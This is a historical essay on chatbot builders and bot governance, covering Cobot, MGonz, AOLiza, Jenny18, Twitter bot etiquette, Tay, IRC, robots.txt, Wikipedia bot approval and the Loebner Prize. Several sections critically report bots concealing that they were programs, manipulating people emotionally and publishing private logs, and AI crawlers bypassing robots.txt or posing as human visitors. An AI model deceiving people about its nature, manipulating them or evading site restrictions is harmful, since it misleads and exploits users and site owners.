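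Cobot had nine actions to choose from. It could stay silent, introduce two players who had not yet interacted in front of it, or comment on the mood of the room ("It sure is quiet"). Four actions brought up sports or politics, two of them by quoting the *Boston Globe*. The last two actions started a "roll call", a local word game in which someone makes an announcement such as "TIRED OF LEWINSKY ROLL CALL" and everyone who agrees joins in.

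Any player could give Cobot feedback by typing "reward" or "punish". Friendly verbs such as "hug" counted as weaker rewards, and "spank" as a weaker punishment. Cobot applied the feedback to its most recent unprompted action. This was sometimes a mistake, because a player might have hugged it for answering a question.

Cobot learned a separate policy for each player, a set of probabilities for the nine actions, and mixed the policies of whoever was in the room. The builders expected a few people to do most of the training and did not want Cobot to follow those people's tastes when they were away. The policies could also depend on circumstances such as how busy the room was, how many of a player's friends were there, or whether there had just been a roll call.

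Cobot took 63,123 of these actions, and players rewarded or punished 3,171 of them, about one in twenty. Some of the rest were choices to stay silent, which few people would think to reward. The feedback came from 254 players, of whom 218 responded to 20 actions or fewer and only 15 responded to 50 or more. One player, whom the builders call User M, responded to 594, nearly a fifth of the actions that drew feedback.

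For most players Cobot learned almost nothing, and each of its nine actions remained about 11 per cent likely. For User M, it learned to choose roll calls 99 per cent of the time. User S, who had responded to 69 actions, preferred comments on the room, which rose to 38 per cent of Cobot's choices for that user. Cobot's behaviour shifted towards each user's preferences when they entered the room and back when they left, so everyone else there also got more roll calls while User M was present.

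Other players' tastes depended on the situation. User O disliked roll calls mainly when Cobot repeated them. User P followed Cobot to its home, a room where it was usually alone, and showed different preferences when training it there than he did in the Living Room.

Cobot's average reward fell, whereas in most experiments of this kind a rising average is the sign of success. Isbell and colleagues explain that players grew bored with actions they had once enjoyed, and that satisfied players saw no need to keep rewarding it. Users M and S fit the second explanation, since they gave less feedback of both kinds even as Cobot's behaviour came to match what they had rewarded. The data don't show whether the other players were content, were bored or had given up on the bot, and no one seems to have asked them.

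This is a serious weakness in using approval to judge whether a bot is treating people well. Most of the approval came from a small group of enthusiasts, and it showed what they enjoyed at the time, not what was good for them or for the rest of the room. The training did little harm because the builders had chosen the actions available to Cobot, and the worst of these was a tedious word game. The same procedure would have taught Cobot to plead with departing players to stay, as some companion apps now do, if that had been one of the available actions and players had hugged Cobot for it.

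### Limits, objections and privacy

Players objected mainly to the noise. Cobot's statistics gave people a reason to interact with it and in front of it, and the Living Room filled up with their queries. The first *Cobot in LambdaMOO* paper (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) acknowledges complaints that the bot had "irreparably changed the nature of the Living Room". Some female characters remarked that more young men were hanging about because of it, though the builders could not tell whether this was true. All of these objections come from the builders' own accounts, which give no count of how many people shared them.

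Isbell and colleagues added several controls to Cobot, which they considered the minimum necessary. Cobot whispered its answers unless the questioner asked for them aloud, and they capped how often it could act unprompted. Any player could restrict it to whispering for a random period. The builders and a set of trusted regulars could also order it to ignore a particular player, and it would occasionally tell that player so. This let some residents take part in enforcement, which Julia's critics never could.

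Cobot recorded only events in its presence and did not report to others what anyone had said. In general, people could ask only about themselves. But anyone could ask who generated the most "spam", and even a question about oneself could reveal something about someone else. When Gabaldon asked aloud about his relationship with Sparklebug, the whole room learned where he stood on her list.

By 2006 players could also opt out of the statistics and still talk to Cobot. The builders' list of safeguards from 2000 does not include this option, so they probably added it later. Players had to opt out themselves, and a newly arrived guest was unlikely to know that Cobot was collecting statistics. Isbell and colleagues do not report how many people opted out.

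The 2006 paper includes a map of who interacted with whom, labelled with hundreds of character names. These were pseudonyms, but players had spent years building reputations under them. On the map, 288 players have Cobot among their most frequent contacts, compared with 151 for HFh. Cobot's lead is partly a result of the method, because Cobot was present for every event it recorded.

Cobot later gained a telephone line. *CobotDS* (Kearns, Isbell and colleagues, 2002) explains that Cobot announced each call to the room, named the caller whose words it was relaying, and held up a sign when the caller began to listen in. But callers could also ask for a summary of the last ten minutes, and the people in the room received no notice of these requests. In the paper's sample call, Cobot reports that two players, neither of them the caller, had "bickered", a label it based on the proportion of hostile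 verbs such as "kick".

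## Bots released on people who had not agreed to talk to one

Charles Isbell spent months getting to know the regulars of LambdaMOO before Cobot started running there. Other builders needed people not to know they were talking to a bot, so they ran their bots through ordinary accounts on university networks and chat services. People there expected to reach a human, and usually no one else was present to warn them. Several of these builders then published what people had said to the bots.

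### MGonz and the man at Drake University

In 1987 Mark Humphrys, an undergraduate at University College Dublin, wrote a version of ELIZA that swore at people. In February 1989, eleven months before Julia first logged in, he connected it to BITNET, a network that carried email and typed messages between universities. Humphrys (2008), in *How my program passed the Turing Test*, explains that BITNET users could log out and leave a program behind to answer messages, usually with a line such as "Back in 2 hours". He altered this program to pass each incoming message to his ELIZA and send back its reply, and he called the result MGonz.

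Anyone who wrote to Humphrys while he was away now got an insult from his account. Most of his friends knew why, and the first few people who didn't soon gave up. On 2 May 1989, somebody at Drake University in Iowa kept replying. The full log, which Humphrys later put on the web, runs from 20:12 to 21:39.

The man asked for Mark, and MGonz replied, "mark isnt here and hes left me to deal with cretins like you". Humphrys was in fact away, but the man kept treating the replies as Humphrys's own, and near the end he was taunting "little markie". He noticed that the lines kept repeating. He asked if two people were using the account, wondered whether the other person had stock phrases stored on the keyboard, and complained that it sounded like a robot. He never concluded that it was one, and apparently found it easier to believe in a rude student using stored phrases than in a program that answered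 private messages.

Humphrys attributes much of this to surprise. Judges at a Turing test contest expect some contestants to be programs, but nobody on BITNET expected to be talking to one. He gives as much credit to the script, which mixed abuse with disbelief and questions about sex. If a message began with "yes", MGonz could answer "i dont believe it". The man first said he had last had sex "yesterday". After MGonz insulted him and asked again, he changed his answer to more than 24 hours ago.

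Humphrys designed MGonz to manipulate people emotionally. He was looking for emotions that "blind the user to reason" and wrote provocations to produce them, but he had much less control over when the program used them. MGonz first brought up sex because the man had asked, "are there two people on your username?" and "there" was on its list of sex words. Humphrys says that the man kept the subject going after that, because the program had no memory. The log only partly supports this, since MGonz asked the man eleven times when he had last had sex, once directly after he had compared it to a robot.

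MGonz had no memory, but this did little to weaken its side of a quarrel. In *Mind vs. Machine*, Christian (2011) calls argument "stateless", meaning that each remark after the first responds only to the one before it. Trading insults therefore doesn't require remembering facts about the other person, as asking a friend about their sister does.

Humphrys could compare the Drake conversation with others in which people knew MGonz was a program. One friend answered its sexual questions for a few lines and then congratulated him on the program. Visitors to later web versions sometimes took offence, and one told it, "you are a rude robot." Humphrys found such conversations short and dull, and concluded that nobody talks for an hour and a half to something they know is a machine, though users of companion chatbots have since done so. His examples suggest that disclosure makes insults much less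 hurtful, but he chose them himself and does not say how many others there were.

MGonz's script included a few lines that identified it as a computer, one of them a complaint about how lonely computers are. Disclosure depended on chance, and the program happened not to use any of these lines that evening, so they gave no protection to the person talking to it.

### Hiding the bot and publishing the log

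Humphrys expected the university to object, so he gave the answering program's file a dull name and wrote a list of about 50 accounts that MGonz was not to answer. Most belonged to computing staff, who could have shut the bot down, and he did not try to protect anyone else from it. A missing space in the list let one staff member through in April 1989, and Humphrys rushed to log in and cover up the conversation. In December the university's computer operator asked him to log off for a backup, and MGonz insulted the operator.

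He saved the Drake log but published nothing until 1995. He says he waited because the log was obscene, and he does not discuss whether the man would have minded. He replaced the names of the man and two other people mentioned in the conversation with labels. But he left in the university, the date, the time of every message and a good deal about the man's sex life, which might be enough for a friend to recognise the man.

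Humphrys writes that he never found out who the man was. But the man had introduced himself by name, and MGonz's code used the sender's account and university, so Humphrys could probably have written to him. Nothing in the chapter suggests that he tried. He comments only briefly on the ethics of surprise, saying that some people may consider it unethical but that chatbots do not perform at their best without it. This explains why a builder would want surprise but gives the other person no reason to accept it.

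### AOLiza and its patients

In 2000 Kevin Fox did the same on AOL Instant Messenger. He connected a freely available version of ELIZA to an account that strangers often tried to talk to, and called the bot AOLiza. Every few days he posted conversations with its latest "patients" on his website.

Some AOL users confided in AOLiza. The blog post *AOLiza conversations* points readers to number 42, a talk with a "fairly desperate" 23-year-old who worked at Starbucks. Techdirt's *AI Fools The Fools!* (2000) treated the collection as comedy, joking that AOL users made friends with the program because they had the same IQ as it did. Neither post discusses whether the users had agreed to appear in the collection.

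On 1 September 2000 a programmer called pudge, who had seen the news coverage, announced a home-made version of Fox's bot in *Eliza, AppleScript, AIM, and Perl* (2000) and offered the code to others "for kicks". Anyone with a Mac and some patience could now run a similar bot on strangers, as Fox had.

Humphrys reports that AOL, the host, was unhappy about AOLiza, but he also describes the bot as still running, so AOL's displeasure seems to have had little effect. In How We Get To Next's *How Bots Were Born From Spam*, the software engineer John Ohno argues that AOL had no incentive to stop bots and too little experience of spam to see where they might lead. AOL's users were also younger and less technical than those of older chat networks, so fewer of them would have recognised ELIZA's technique of turning statements into questions.

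### Jenny18

Jake Kaufman's Jenny18 ran on IRC in 2001 and 2002 and posed as an 18-year-old woman who wanted sexual conversation. Kaufman's background was in music, not programming, and he put his effort into the script. He told Humphrys that realistic replies mattered more than learning algorithms for "fooling random people", so he had written 500 ways for the bot to say "Huh?" or "I don't understand". A person who takes a vague reply for shyness or distraction will keep the conversation going himself.

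Humphrys wrote that Jenny18 worked extremely well. Men asked it for photographs and telephone calls, and at least one appears from the log to have reached orgasm while typing to it. Kaufman posted the logs online. The blog Wetmachine attributed the bot's success to its users' stupidity and compared them to turkeys that try to mate with a plastic head on a stick.

Humphrys thought it wrong to assume that these men were pathetic. He suggested that Jenny18 might be a public service that gave lonely people a pleasant fantasy and perhaps some confidence for meeting women offline. This view is more generous than most, but his only evidence was the logs, which end when each man leaves the chat. Nobody seems to have asked a user how he felt when he learned that Jenny18 was a bot, or when he found his messages on a website.

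Consent was a more serious matter here than with MGonz. A man who agreed to sexual talk with a woman had not agreed to it with a program, let alone in front of an audience. An ELIZA-style script also could not tell whether the person typing was an adult. Humphrys had removed the name of the man at Drake, but he printed the nicknames of Jenny18's users in his chapter. People who chat with someone regularly know that person's nickname well, even though it is not a legal name. Humphrys also observed that people will disclose sexual details only when they believe nobody else is reading, so the bot's success depended on users believing something its builder knew was false.

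### Epstein and "Ivana"

The psychologist Robert Epstein should have been hard to fool, because he had directed the Loebner Prize contest in the early 1990s and was co-editing the book in which Humphrys's chapter would appear. *From Russia, with Love* (Epstein, 2007) describes how he wrote to a woman on a dating site and got warm replies in poor English. "Ivana" soon admitted that she lived in Russia, not in California as her profile said. They exchanged emails for nearly four months.

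After two months Epstein began to worry. Ivana never proposed a telephone call, kept writing about her mother and friends, and ignored his remarks about Russian politics. In January she described a walk in the park, but he looked up the weather in her city and found that it was 12 degrees Fahrenheit (about –11 °C) and snowing heavily. She ignored his question about that too. He then sent her a line of random letters, signed "With love", and Ivana replied with another long letter about her mother.

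Epstein concluded that he had been corresponding with a chatbot, whose anonymous programmer was probably somewhere in Russia or Europe. The gibberish test shows that nobody was reading his emails carefully, but a human swindler sending the same series of prepared letters to many men would also have ignored the gibberish. The case is good evidence that an expert can be fooled, but it is only weak evidence that a bot fooled him, because Epstein never identified the sender.

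*Perhaps there's something wrong with me* (Liston, 2007), a post on a computer security site, reported that a Russian website was selling a flirting chatbot with ten personalities. The sellers claimed that it could get men to hand over phone numbers, addresses and photographs. Their claim was advertising rather than a test result, but it shows that someone had seen a commercial use for the method behind Jenny18.

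Epstein blamed himself as well as the programming. He had wanted to believe that a beautiful young woman cared about him, and her bad English had lowered his expectations of the replies. He could also tell the story himself, as a joke at his own expense, and he returned to it on the radio programme Radiolab (2011). The man at Drake and the young Starbucks worker could not choose how their stories reached the public.

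### An etiquette for Twitter bots

Twitter gave hobbyists an API, a channel through which a program can read and post messages. Many of the bots they built were jokes or small artworks with no persona to speak of. They worked in public, and the usual complaint was that a bot had butted into somebody's conversation. Kazemi (2013), in *Basic Twitter bot etiquette*, offered other builders four rules for a bot that would not be obnoxious and would run less risk of a ban:

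- "Don't @mention people who haven't opted in." A mention puts a person's username in a tweet, which draws that person's attention to it.
- "Don't follow Twitter users who haven't opted in." Spambots followed people in bulk, often because they had used some keyword such as "iPad".
- "Don't use a pre-existing hashtag." A hashtag gathers everyone's tweets on one subject, and advertisers' bots were filling popular ones with junk.
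- "Don't go over your rate limits." These are Twitter's caps on how often a program may use the API.

Darius Kazemi, who made many such bots, also explained how to collect consent automatically. A person could send the bot "mention me", and the program would add them to a list of people it was allowed to mention. The bot could occasionally tweet an invitation to join. Kazemi did not describe a command for leaving the list, though a builder could have added one in the same way.

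Twitter's interests supported most of this. It capped API use, disliked mass following, and called the misuse of hashtags "hashtag pollution". But a single unwelcome mention from a bot looked much like one from a rude person, so whether a builder spared strangers such mentions rested largely on goodwill. Kazemi's example of bad manners was RedScareBot, which replied to strangers who tweeted about communism and was evidently still active when he wrote.

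Builders disagreed about how far the consent rule went. Ohno calls RedScareBot "subversive" and praises StealthMountain, which corrected strangers' spelling, as "educational". He also approves of an ELIZA bot that picked fights with people using hashtags connected with Gamergate, a harassment campaign directed largely at women in the video game world. The harassers would then waste their abuse on a program. Like MGonz, the bot relied on people not knowing they were talking to a program, though more people would approve of its targets. A consent rule gives strangers little assurance if builders can make exceptions for anyone they disapprove of.

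Other hobbyists arrived at similar rules. In a later programming guide, *taming your dotnet twitter bots with rules*, the bots reply only when someone mentions them directly, and only once per request. They also ignore profanity where possible. These posts record what a few conscientious builders recommended, but nobody seems to have counted how many bots complied.

None of Kazemi's four rules requires a bot to disclose that it is one. He may have thought it obvious, since many bots had "bot" in their names. *The bot scare* (Kazemi, 2019) defines a bot as a computer that tries to talk to people through a technology designed for people to talk to each other. By this definition, a recorded campaign call is a bot, but an error message is not. Strangers are vulnerable because they normally assume that a message sent through such a channel came from a person.

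The same essay describes how the meaning of "bot" changed after the 2016 American election. People began to use it for paid propagandists, and then for anyone whose politics they disliked. Critics called David Hogg, a survivor of the Parkland school shooting, a "paid bot". Social media users' warnings to each other about bots became less useful as a result. A Twitter user in 2018 knew what a bot was, unlike Barry in 1992, but could not tell whether "he's a bot" was a warning or an insult.

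### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenage girl, on Twitter. People got it to repeat racist and abusive remarks, and Microsoft took it offline within a day.

Tay didn't hide that it was a program, and the people who taught it slurs had chosen to talk to it, so it satisfied the main idea behind Kazemi's etiquette. The result was still a disaster, because the tweets were public and the people they targeted hadn't agreed to anything. An opt-in rule covers the two parties to a conversation but not the people they talk about.

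People who knew hobbyist bots were not persuaded that the public had corrupted an innocent machine. The newsletter Exolymph, which interviewed bot makers, called the affair an "utterly predictable catastrophe". It had also used bot maker Courtney Stanton's work to argue that a coherent bot comes from careful human planning, not from "magical AI". New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* quotes Caroline Sinders's judgement that a bot which people can teach to be racist has "a design flaw". By that judgement, builders are responsible even for sentences they did not write.

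Cobot's users could train only which of nine fixed actions it chose, whereas Tay's builders let users influence what it said. Sinders's standard is harder to meet for a persona that runs on a language model, but the builder or host can still test how the persona responds to provocation before releasing it. The company that built Tay also withdrew it, so the episode is little evidence of whether Twitter would have stepped in.

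### The end of free access

In February 2023 Twitter announced it would stop offering free access to its API. The free tier that replaced it let programs post a limited number of tweets but not read other people's. The cheapest tier with proper reading rights cost $100 a month, and many hobbyists shut their bots down.

The change applied to polite and rude bots alike. A bot that posted a picture every few hours could keep running on the free tier, but one that waited for people to write "mention me" could no longer see their requests. The builders who had followed Kazemi's advice most carefully had relied on the host's free tools to do so, and could now continue only if they paid. A spammer who made money from a bot could treat the fee as a business expense.

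### What opting in covers

Kazemi's rules would have protected few of the people whom the earlier bots fooled. The man at Drake wrote to Humphrys's account first, AOLiza's patients generally started the conversation, and Ivana was answering an email from Epstein. A ban on contacting strangers would have helped the people RedScareBot bothered, but not these people, who needed to be told they were talking to a bot.

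On a companion platform, the user typically chooses a persona, reads its description and opens the chat. This is the kind of clear opt-in Kazemi wanted, but it settles very little about what the persona may do next. Leira knew Julia was a bot and still missed it. Someone who chooses to chat with a gruff ferry captain has not agreed to let him plead with them to stay, or to let the developer read the conversation, as some developers of small sites can.

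The norm is still useful where a persona messages the user first. A notification that a character misses the user is an unsolicited message of the kind Kazemi objected to, and an app could ask permission for it separately from permission to chat. Publication also needs its own consent. Mauldin, Humphrys, Fox and Kaufman all held logs of people who thought they were speaking privately to a person, and each decided alone how much to publish. Anyone who runs a persona site and stores its chats can make the same decision, and a user can know that the character is a program without knowing who else might read the chats.

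## Rules set by hosts: IRC networks, robots.txt and Wikipedia

Darius Kazemi's etiquette for Twitter bots depended mainly on builders' goodwill, but elsewhere hosts made the rules. During the 1990s, many server operators on EFnet, the main IRC network, banned bots, and website owners began posting requests that robots stay out of certain pages. Wikipedia later required builders to apply for permission before running a bot.

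These bots guarded chat channels, fetched web pages or tidied discussion pages, and hardly any were companions. The trouble they caused was mostly disruption, which hosts noticed quickly. The comparison is therefore evidence of what a host needs to make builders follow a rule, but not of whether any rule would reduce emotional manipulation or help someone attached to a persona, because a host may never notice those harms unless it reads private conversations.

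### EFnet and the one permissive server

The servers of an IRC network all carry the same channels, but each server has its own administrators. Whoever creates a channel becomes its operator and can remove people or make others operators. On EFnet, outsiders could seize a channel during a netsplit, when a broken link cut one server off from the rest. Someone alone in the channel on the cut-off server could become its operator there and keep that status when the servers reconnected.

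Andrew Leonard's 1996 *Wired* article *Bots Are Hot!* opens with a takeover of #riskybus, an IRC channel where a bot ran a quiz. Two attackers had left their own bot on a server at MIT. When that server split from the network, the bot copied itself under every player's nickname. IRC did not allow two users to share a nickname, so when the servers reconnected, the clash threw the players off and left the attackers in control of the channel.

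Regulars defended themselves with guard bots, which stayed in a channel day and night and stripped attackers of operator status. Carlo Wood, a Dutch programmer, wrote some of these for an EFnet channel he had started for gay teenagers. In Undernet's *A Decade of Internet Relay Chat* (2021), the log of an online event for IRC's tenth birthday, Wood recalls that a few EFnet staff disliked the channel's rules and kept disrupting it, so he learned to program and wrote the bots in 400 hours. His bot also asked newcomers their age and eventually stored answers from about 20,000 accounts. He says people often answered 21, then later came back under another nickname and answered 13. This is one man's recollection, but it suggests that self-reported ages were no more reliable then than they are now. Wood does not mention any rule about what a bot could record.

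Most of the people who ran EFnet's servers disliked bots. According to Leonard, many servers outlawed them, and administrators would "K-line" a bot's owner, which barred that person from connecting. But a K-line applied only to the server that set it. A bot could reach the same channels and people through a more permissive server, so one such server was enough to expose the whole network. EFnet's administrators quarrelled too much to agree on a network-wide technical fix.

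Bot owners looked for servers that allowed bots. In February 1997 someone on a mailing list for Macintosh users of the NetBSD operating system asked where bots were still allowed, having heard that administrators everywhere were getting stricter. Allen (1997), in *Re: #macunix-Bots and Help*, recommended Eskimo.com. It and several other internet providers had left EFnet after a political dispute and started a network that allowed bots. Sixteen years later, Deep Toaster (2013), in *EFnet bot policies*, passed on a list of which EFnet servers tolerated bots and named five to avoid.

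The administrators also had to decide what a bot was. *Common bot confusion*, an undated page from the Finnish server Funet, accepts a quiet program that gives out operator status when asked by a person, but treats the same program as a bot abusing the server if it starts removing people on its own. Users who had automated an ordinary chat program would protest that they had never run a bot, but the Finnish administrators judged a program by what it did.

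### Undernet's central bot

Undernet formed around the start of 1993, when a handful of small networks merged. The founder of one had first set it up to test bots. Undernet's administrators had the same arguments as EFnet's. According to the history on its website (Undernet, 2020), a "great bot debate" that April ended with a ban on "remote bots" and left each server to set its own policy on other bots. Leonard wrote that Undernet banned channel-guarding bots outright, which seems too strong. In a user guide, loki (2020) still tells people to check a server's message of the day to find out whether it allows bots.

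Undernet's main achievement was to remove the need for channels to run their own guard bots. In June 1993 Carlo Wood, who had moved there from EFnet, released a change to the server software that let servers check when a channel was first created. A person who recreated a channel during a netsplit could no longer keep control of it once the split ended. Early in 1995 the network added an official guard bot called X, and a twin called W followed in July. According to Undernet's channel service guidelines (1995), the service "replaces the need for a bot on a channel."

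To get X for a channel, a user sent a committee of volunteers a name, an email address, a description of the channel and the names of ten supporters. The committee posted the request publicly and allowed 14 days for objections. If nobody objected, X joined the channel for a 14-day trial and then stayed, unless the channel's manager abused X or too few people used the channel. Each person could normally register only one channel.

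Undernet's bot X was much more powerful than anything a user could write. Undernet's *Channel Service Frequently Asked Questions* explains that X and W ran as servers and could regain operator status if they lost it. Administrators had also changed the software on some servers so that nobody could remove the two bots. The administrators benefited too, because one bot watching many channels put less load on the network than a separate bot in each. In March 1996 Undernet's *Channel Operator's FAQ* asked people not to run their own protective scripts on registered channels, because a script might mistake X for an attacker and fight it, and the guidelines had already warned that X would win.

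Wood said at the birthday event that Undernet had solved the takeover problem, and Leonard reports that its users found it more peaceful than EFnet. Both are sympathetic sources, and neither had figures. In some weeks the service received more than 250 applications, and a single volunteer checked them all. The committee excluded channels for pirated software and child pornography but otherwise refused to judge how people ran their channels, because it thought policing every registered channel would be overwhelming. In 1997 Undernet's administrators voted against abolishing the service. X was still running in 2020, and by then an applicant needed only five supporters.

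A host can replace users' bots with its own when many people want the same thing from a bot. IRC channel owners wanted security and did not care whose program provided it. But people choose a persona because it differs from others, so a single host-made character cannot replace thousands of user-made ones.

### A request that robots could ignore

The web had no administrators who could K-line anyone. Its robots were programs without personas that fetched pages and followed their links to others, usually to build an index for a search engine. Michael Mauldin, who built Julia, gave up TinyMUD to write one for what became the search company Lycos. A badly written robot could request hundreds of pages in a few moments and crash a site. Each request looked to the server like one from a human reader.

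Martijn Koster, an engineer at the British software company Nexor, was among the first people whose sites had this problem. He proposed that a website's owner should put a text file named robots.txt on the site, listing the areas that robots should avoid and, if necessary, naming particular robots. A robot that followed the proposal would read this file first. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) describes the result as a consensus that most robot authors on a mailing list had reached by 30 June 1994, and states that "it is not enforced by anybody". Three days later, Koster (1994) reported in *ANNOUNCE* that most of the robots in operation already used the standard or that their authors had promised to support it soon.

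According to Leonard, reports of abuse had fallen sharply by the end of 1994. He gives no numbers, and some of the improvement may have come from Koster's separate guidelines for robot writers, which asked them to limit how quickly their programs requested pages. Still, a rule with no penalty seems to have worked for about a year.

In the summer of 1995, complaints about robots rose again. Alex Cohen, who ran the robot of a web directory company called McKinley, found that another robot had ignored his robots.txt file and swept through his site. He suspected a rival directory of trying to copy his list of addresses but could not prove it. Leonard gives two explanations for the increase. First, many more people could now write a robot, and the physicist Paul Ginsparg, who recorded every robot that blundered through his archive of scientific papers, expected a new batch of clueless beginners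 each month. Second, investors were paying for large indexes of the web, and the companies had begun to treat their robots' methods as trade secrets. Koster went to work on AOL's robot.

### AI crawlers and the same file

Website owners still use robots.txt, now often to keep out AI companies' bots. How well it works depends on the kind of bot. Some crawlers collect text to train models, while page fetchers load a single page when somebody asks a chatbot a question.

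The highest estimates of how often AI bots ignore robots.txt come from TollBit, which sells bot monitoring and licensing to publishers and so benefits if they are worried. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reports that 13 per cent of AI bots' requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, about four times an earlier figure. Digiday reports that TollBit's figure for the last quarter of that year was 30 per cent. PPC Land (2026) relays a TollBit finding that, in the first half of 2026, about 15 per cent of the page fetchers it identified on European sites had reached pages those sites had placed off limits. The last figure covers only one kind of bot on one continent, so it does not show that compliance improved in 2026.

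Academic research suggests the problem is milder. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) cites one study in which the major AI crawlers generally respected robots.txt and another that found moderate compliance, with some violations by bots using false names. *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers put robots.txt files on their own servers and found that compliance varied by category of bot.

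Part of the disagreement is about which bots robots.txt covers. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the promise to obey robots.txt from its description of ChatGPT's page fetcher. It now says the rules may not apply because a person asked for the page. Perplexity and Google take a similar view of their own fetchers, while Anthropic says all three of its bots obey the file. TollBit counts every request for a forbidden page as a violation, including those that OpenAI considers legitimate. A companion chatbot company could make the same argument about a rule against unsolicited messages, claiming that users asked for the messages when they chose the persona.

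Conditions now resemble those of 1995, but with many more bots and much more money. Fortune (2026) quotes an estimate by the security company HUMAN that traffic from AI agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851 per cent in a year. Website owners have responded by looking for a host that can block bots. In September 2026, Cloudflare, which handles traffic for more than a fifth of web domains, began blocking training crawlers and AI agents by default from pages with advertisements on newly joined sites. Bots can't ignore this block as easily as they can robots.txt, but Cloudflare has to recognise them first, and some AI bots pass themselves off as human visitors.

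### How Wikipedia approves a bot

Wikipedia lets almost anyone edit, but has stricter rules for programs. In a chapter of Lovink and Tkacz's *Critical Point of View* (2011), the researcher R. Stuart Geiger reports that bots made about 16 per cent of edits to the English-language edition and accounted for 17 of its 20 most active editors. An editor who wants to run one goes through several steps:

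1. The editor registers a separate account for the bot, so that others can tell its edits from those of its builder.
2. The editor publishes a proposal that explains what the bot will do. Members of a volunteer committee, the Bot Approval Group, ask questions, and any other editor can comment.
3. The committee can ask for a short trial, usually with a limit on the number of edits or days, and inspect the results. Wikipedia's written bot policy has long provided for this.
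4. If the committee approves the task, the bot's account receives a flag. This marks it as a bot and also hides its edits from the lists of recent changes that editors normally check.
5. The builder remains responsible for the bot and is expected to answer complaints. Administrators can block the account if the bot malfunctions or does something the committee has not approved.

The flag makes the approval more important, because people look less closely at a bot once it has one.

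One of these bots, AntiVandalBot, briefly had a persona. In November 2006 the bot, which reversed vandalism, was a candidate for the committee that settles Wikipedia's worst disputes. Its builder, Tawker, wrote a statement in the bot's voice, promising to be neutral because "I am only lines of code". When an editor deleted the statement, Tawker had the bot restore it as if reverting vandalism. The candidacy annoyed some people, particularly when Tawker denied speaking through the bot, but nobody had reason to think AntiVandalBot was human.

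### The bot that signed other people's comments

A few weeks later, an editor called Hagerman proposed HagermanBot, which would automatically add missing signatures to comments on discussion pages. Wikipedia's guidelines recommend signing these comments, and volunteers had been adding missing signatures by hand. Tawker, who was also a member of the Bot Approval Group, asked for a demonstration and a technical detail, then approved the bot about a day later. No other editor took part in the discussion.

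HagermanBot signed 790 comments on its first day. An editor named Sensemaker, who preferred to type his name by hand, found that the bot kept adding a second signature and asked Hagerman how to stop it. Hagerman agreed within ten minutes to exclude him and changed the code soon afterwards, but reversed his decision when another editor pointed out that Sensemaker's comments had no date. Sensemaker appealed to the Bot Approval Group. Other people complained that the bot embarrassed them by signing their comments before they could do so themselves, or that nobody had given Hagerman the right to alter their words.

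Hagerman could point out that the committee had approved the bot and that the guideline supported what it did. But the editors who objected had accepted the guideline when a volunteer occasionally enforced it, and it seemed different to them when a program enforced it instantly and everywhere. Rich Farmbrough, an experienced editor, thought Hagerman was right about the guideline but should still let people opt out, because people would only accept bots that were "better behaved than people". Hagerman agreed the next day. Geiger could follow the dispute in Wikipedia's public records, which makes it much better evidence than most of what survives about Julia or MGonz, though it is a single case that Geiger chose because it was contentious.

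Farmbrough then created a tag that editors could put on their own pages to tell bots to keep away. Bots could ignore it, as they could robots.txt, but the Bot Approval Group could ask for compliance before approving a bot, and it later rejected some bots that gave editors no way to opt out. One builder wrote a 75-line function to check for the tag, which others soon cut to four lines and translated into five programming languages. The standard kits for writing Wikipedia bots eventually had the check switched on by default, so builders who used them got it automatically, just as hobbyists who copied Mauldin's code for Colin had got its evasive answers.

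PocKleanBot left messages for people whose articles needed work. Its builder released it without approval, and Wikipedia promptly banned it. He argued that the bot would be useless if it could not send unsolicited messages, but the committee insisted on an opt-out, and he withdrew the bot.

### Knowing whose bot it is

EFnet's administrators and website owners often could not tell who was behind a bot, so they blocked whole providers or networks. loki's guide warns Undernet users that a K-line may cover an entire internet provider, so a person can be barred because of a stranger's bots. In November 1995, a robot running from several Norwegian servers overwhelmed the World Birthday Web's provider, which then shut out a network of Norwegian addresses. Sensemaker, by contrast, knew to write on Hagerman's page. He needed only an account that Hagerman cared about and regularly checked, not Hagerman's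 legal name.

Libera.Chat, a present-day IRC network, lets a program identify itself as a bot with a mark that other users' software can see. *New And Upcoming Features* points out that the mark does not show who is responsible for the bot. ICQ-Chat, a smaller network, encourages but does not require the mark in its *Network Bot policy*, which does require every bot to have an owner whom administrators can contact. A companion site needs both a label and a contactable owner for each character, because the label helps users recognize that the character is artificial but does not show the site whom to hold responsible.

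Wikipedia could not stop PocKleanBot from starting, but its ban covered the whole site, whereas an EFnet ban covered only one server. A company that hosts personas can also enforce a ban across its whole site, but builders and users can leave for a less strict one, as EFnet's bot owners did.

The larger difference is that a persona's host may have less reason to restrict it. Koster's mailing list worked while robot authors and website owners belonged to the same small community and disliked the same crashes. Wikipedia's bot builders were editors who needed other editors to tolerate their bots, and Undernet's administrators had to deal with the takeovers themselves. A persona that begs people not to log off doesn't crash anything or bother other users. It may also make money for the host, which is a reason for legislatures to put duties on the host as well as the builder.

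## Contest builders and bot-hosting sites: the Loebner Prize, AIML and Personality Forge

The yearly Loebner Prize contest judged bots by how human they seemed, whereas EFnet's administrators and Wikipedia's volunteers judged them by the trouble they caused. For almost three decades, many hobbyist builders took their aims from the contest. Others wrote personas for hosting sites, where visitors generally knew they were talking to a program. Both kinds of builder argued about their work on mailing lists and forums, and some of those discussions have been lost. In *What are chatbots?*, mendicott (2017), a blogger from this community, recalls that the prize's regulars had a very good mailing list until somebody deleted it in a fit of passion. Builders from perhaps a dozen other forums gradually gathered at chatbots.org.

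### A prize for seeming human

The first Loebner Prize contest took place at Boston's Computer Museum in November 1991. Hugh Loebner, a businessman who said he had always wanted computers to do all the work, paid for it. He offered $100,000 for the first program to pass a full Turing test and a smaller prize, $1,500 that year, for the best entry.

*Turing Test, Etc* (Seibel, 1992) draws on 169 pages of transcripts, which the museum sold to Seibel for $24. Ten judges each spent 14 minutes at each of eight terminals, six connected to programs and two to people. The organisers restricted each terminal to one topic, such as Burgundy wine or Shakespeare's plays, because no program at the time could handle an open conversation. They recruited the judges through a newspaper advertisement and had each applicant chat with ELIZA on a laptop. More than half of the applicants took ELIZA for a person,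 though the laptop wasn't wired to anything.

In *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (1997), Hutchens explains how the Loebner Prize was scored. Each judge ranked the terminals from least to most human and marked the point where the programs ended and the people began. The organisers then calculated each terminal's median rank across the judges. A program with a higher median than at least one of the people would win the $100,000.

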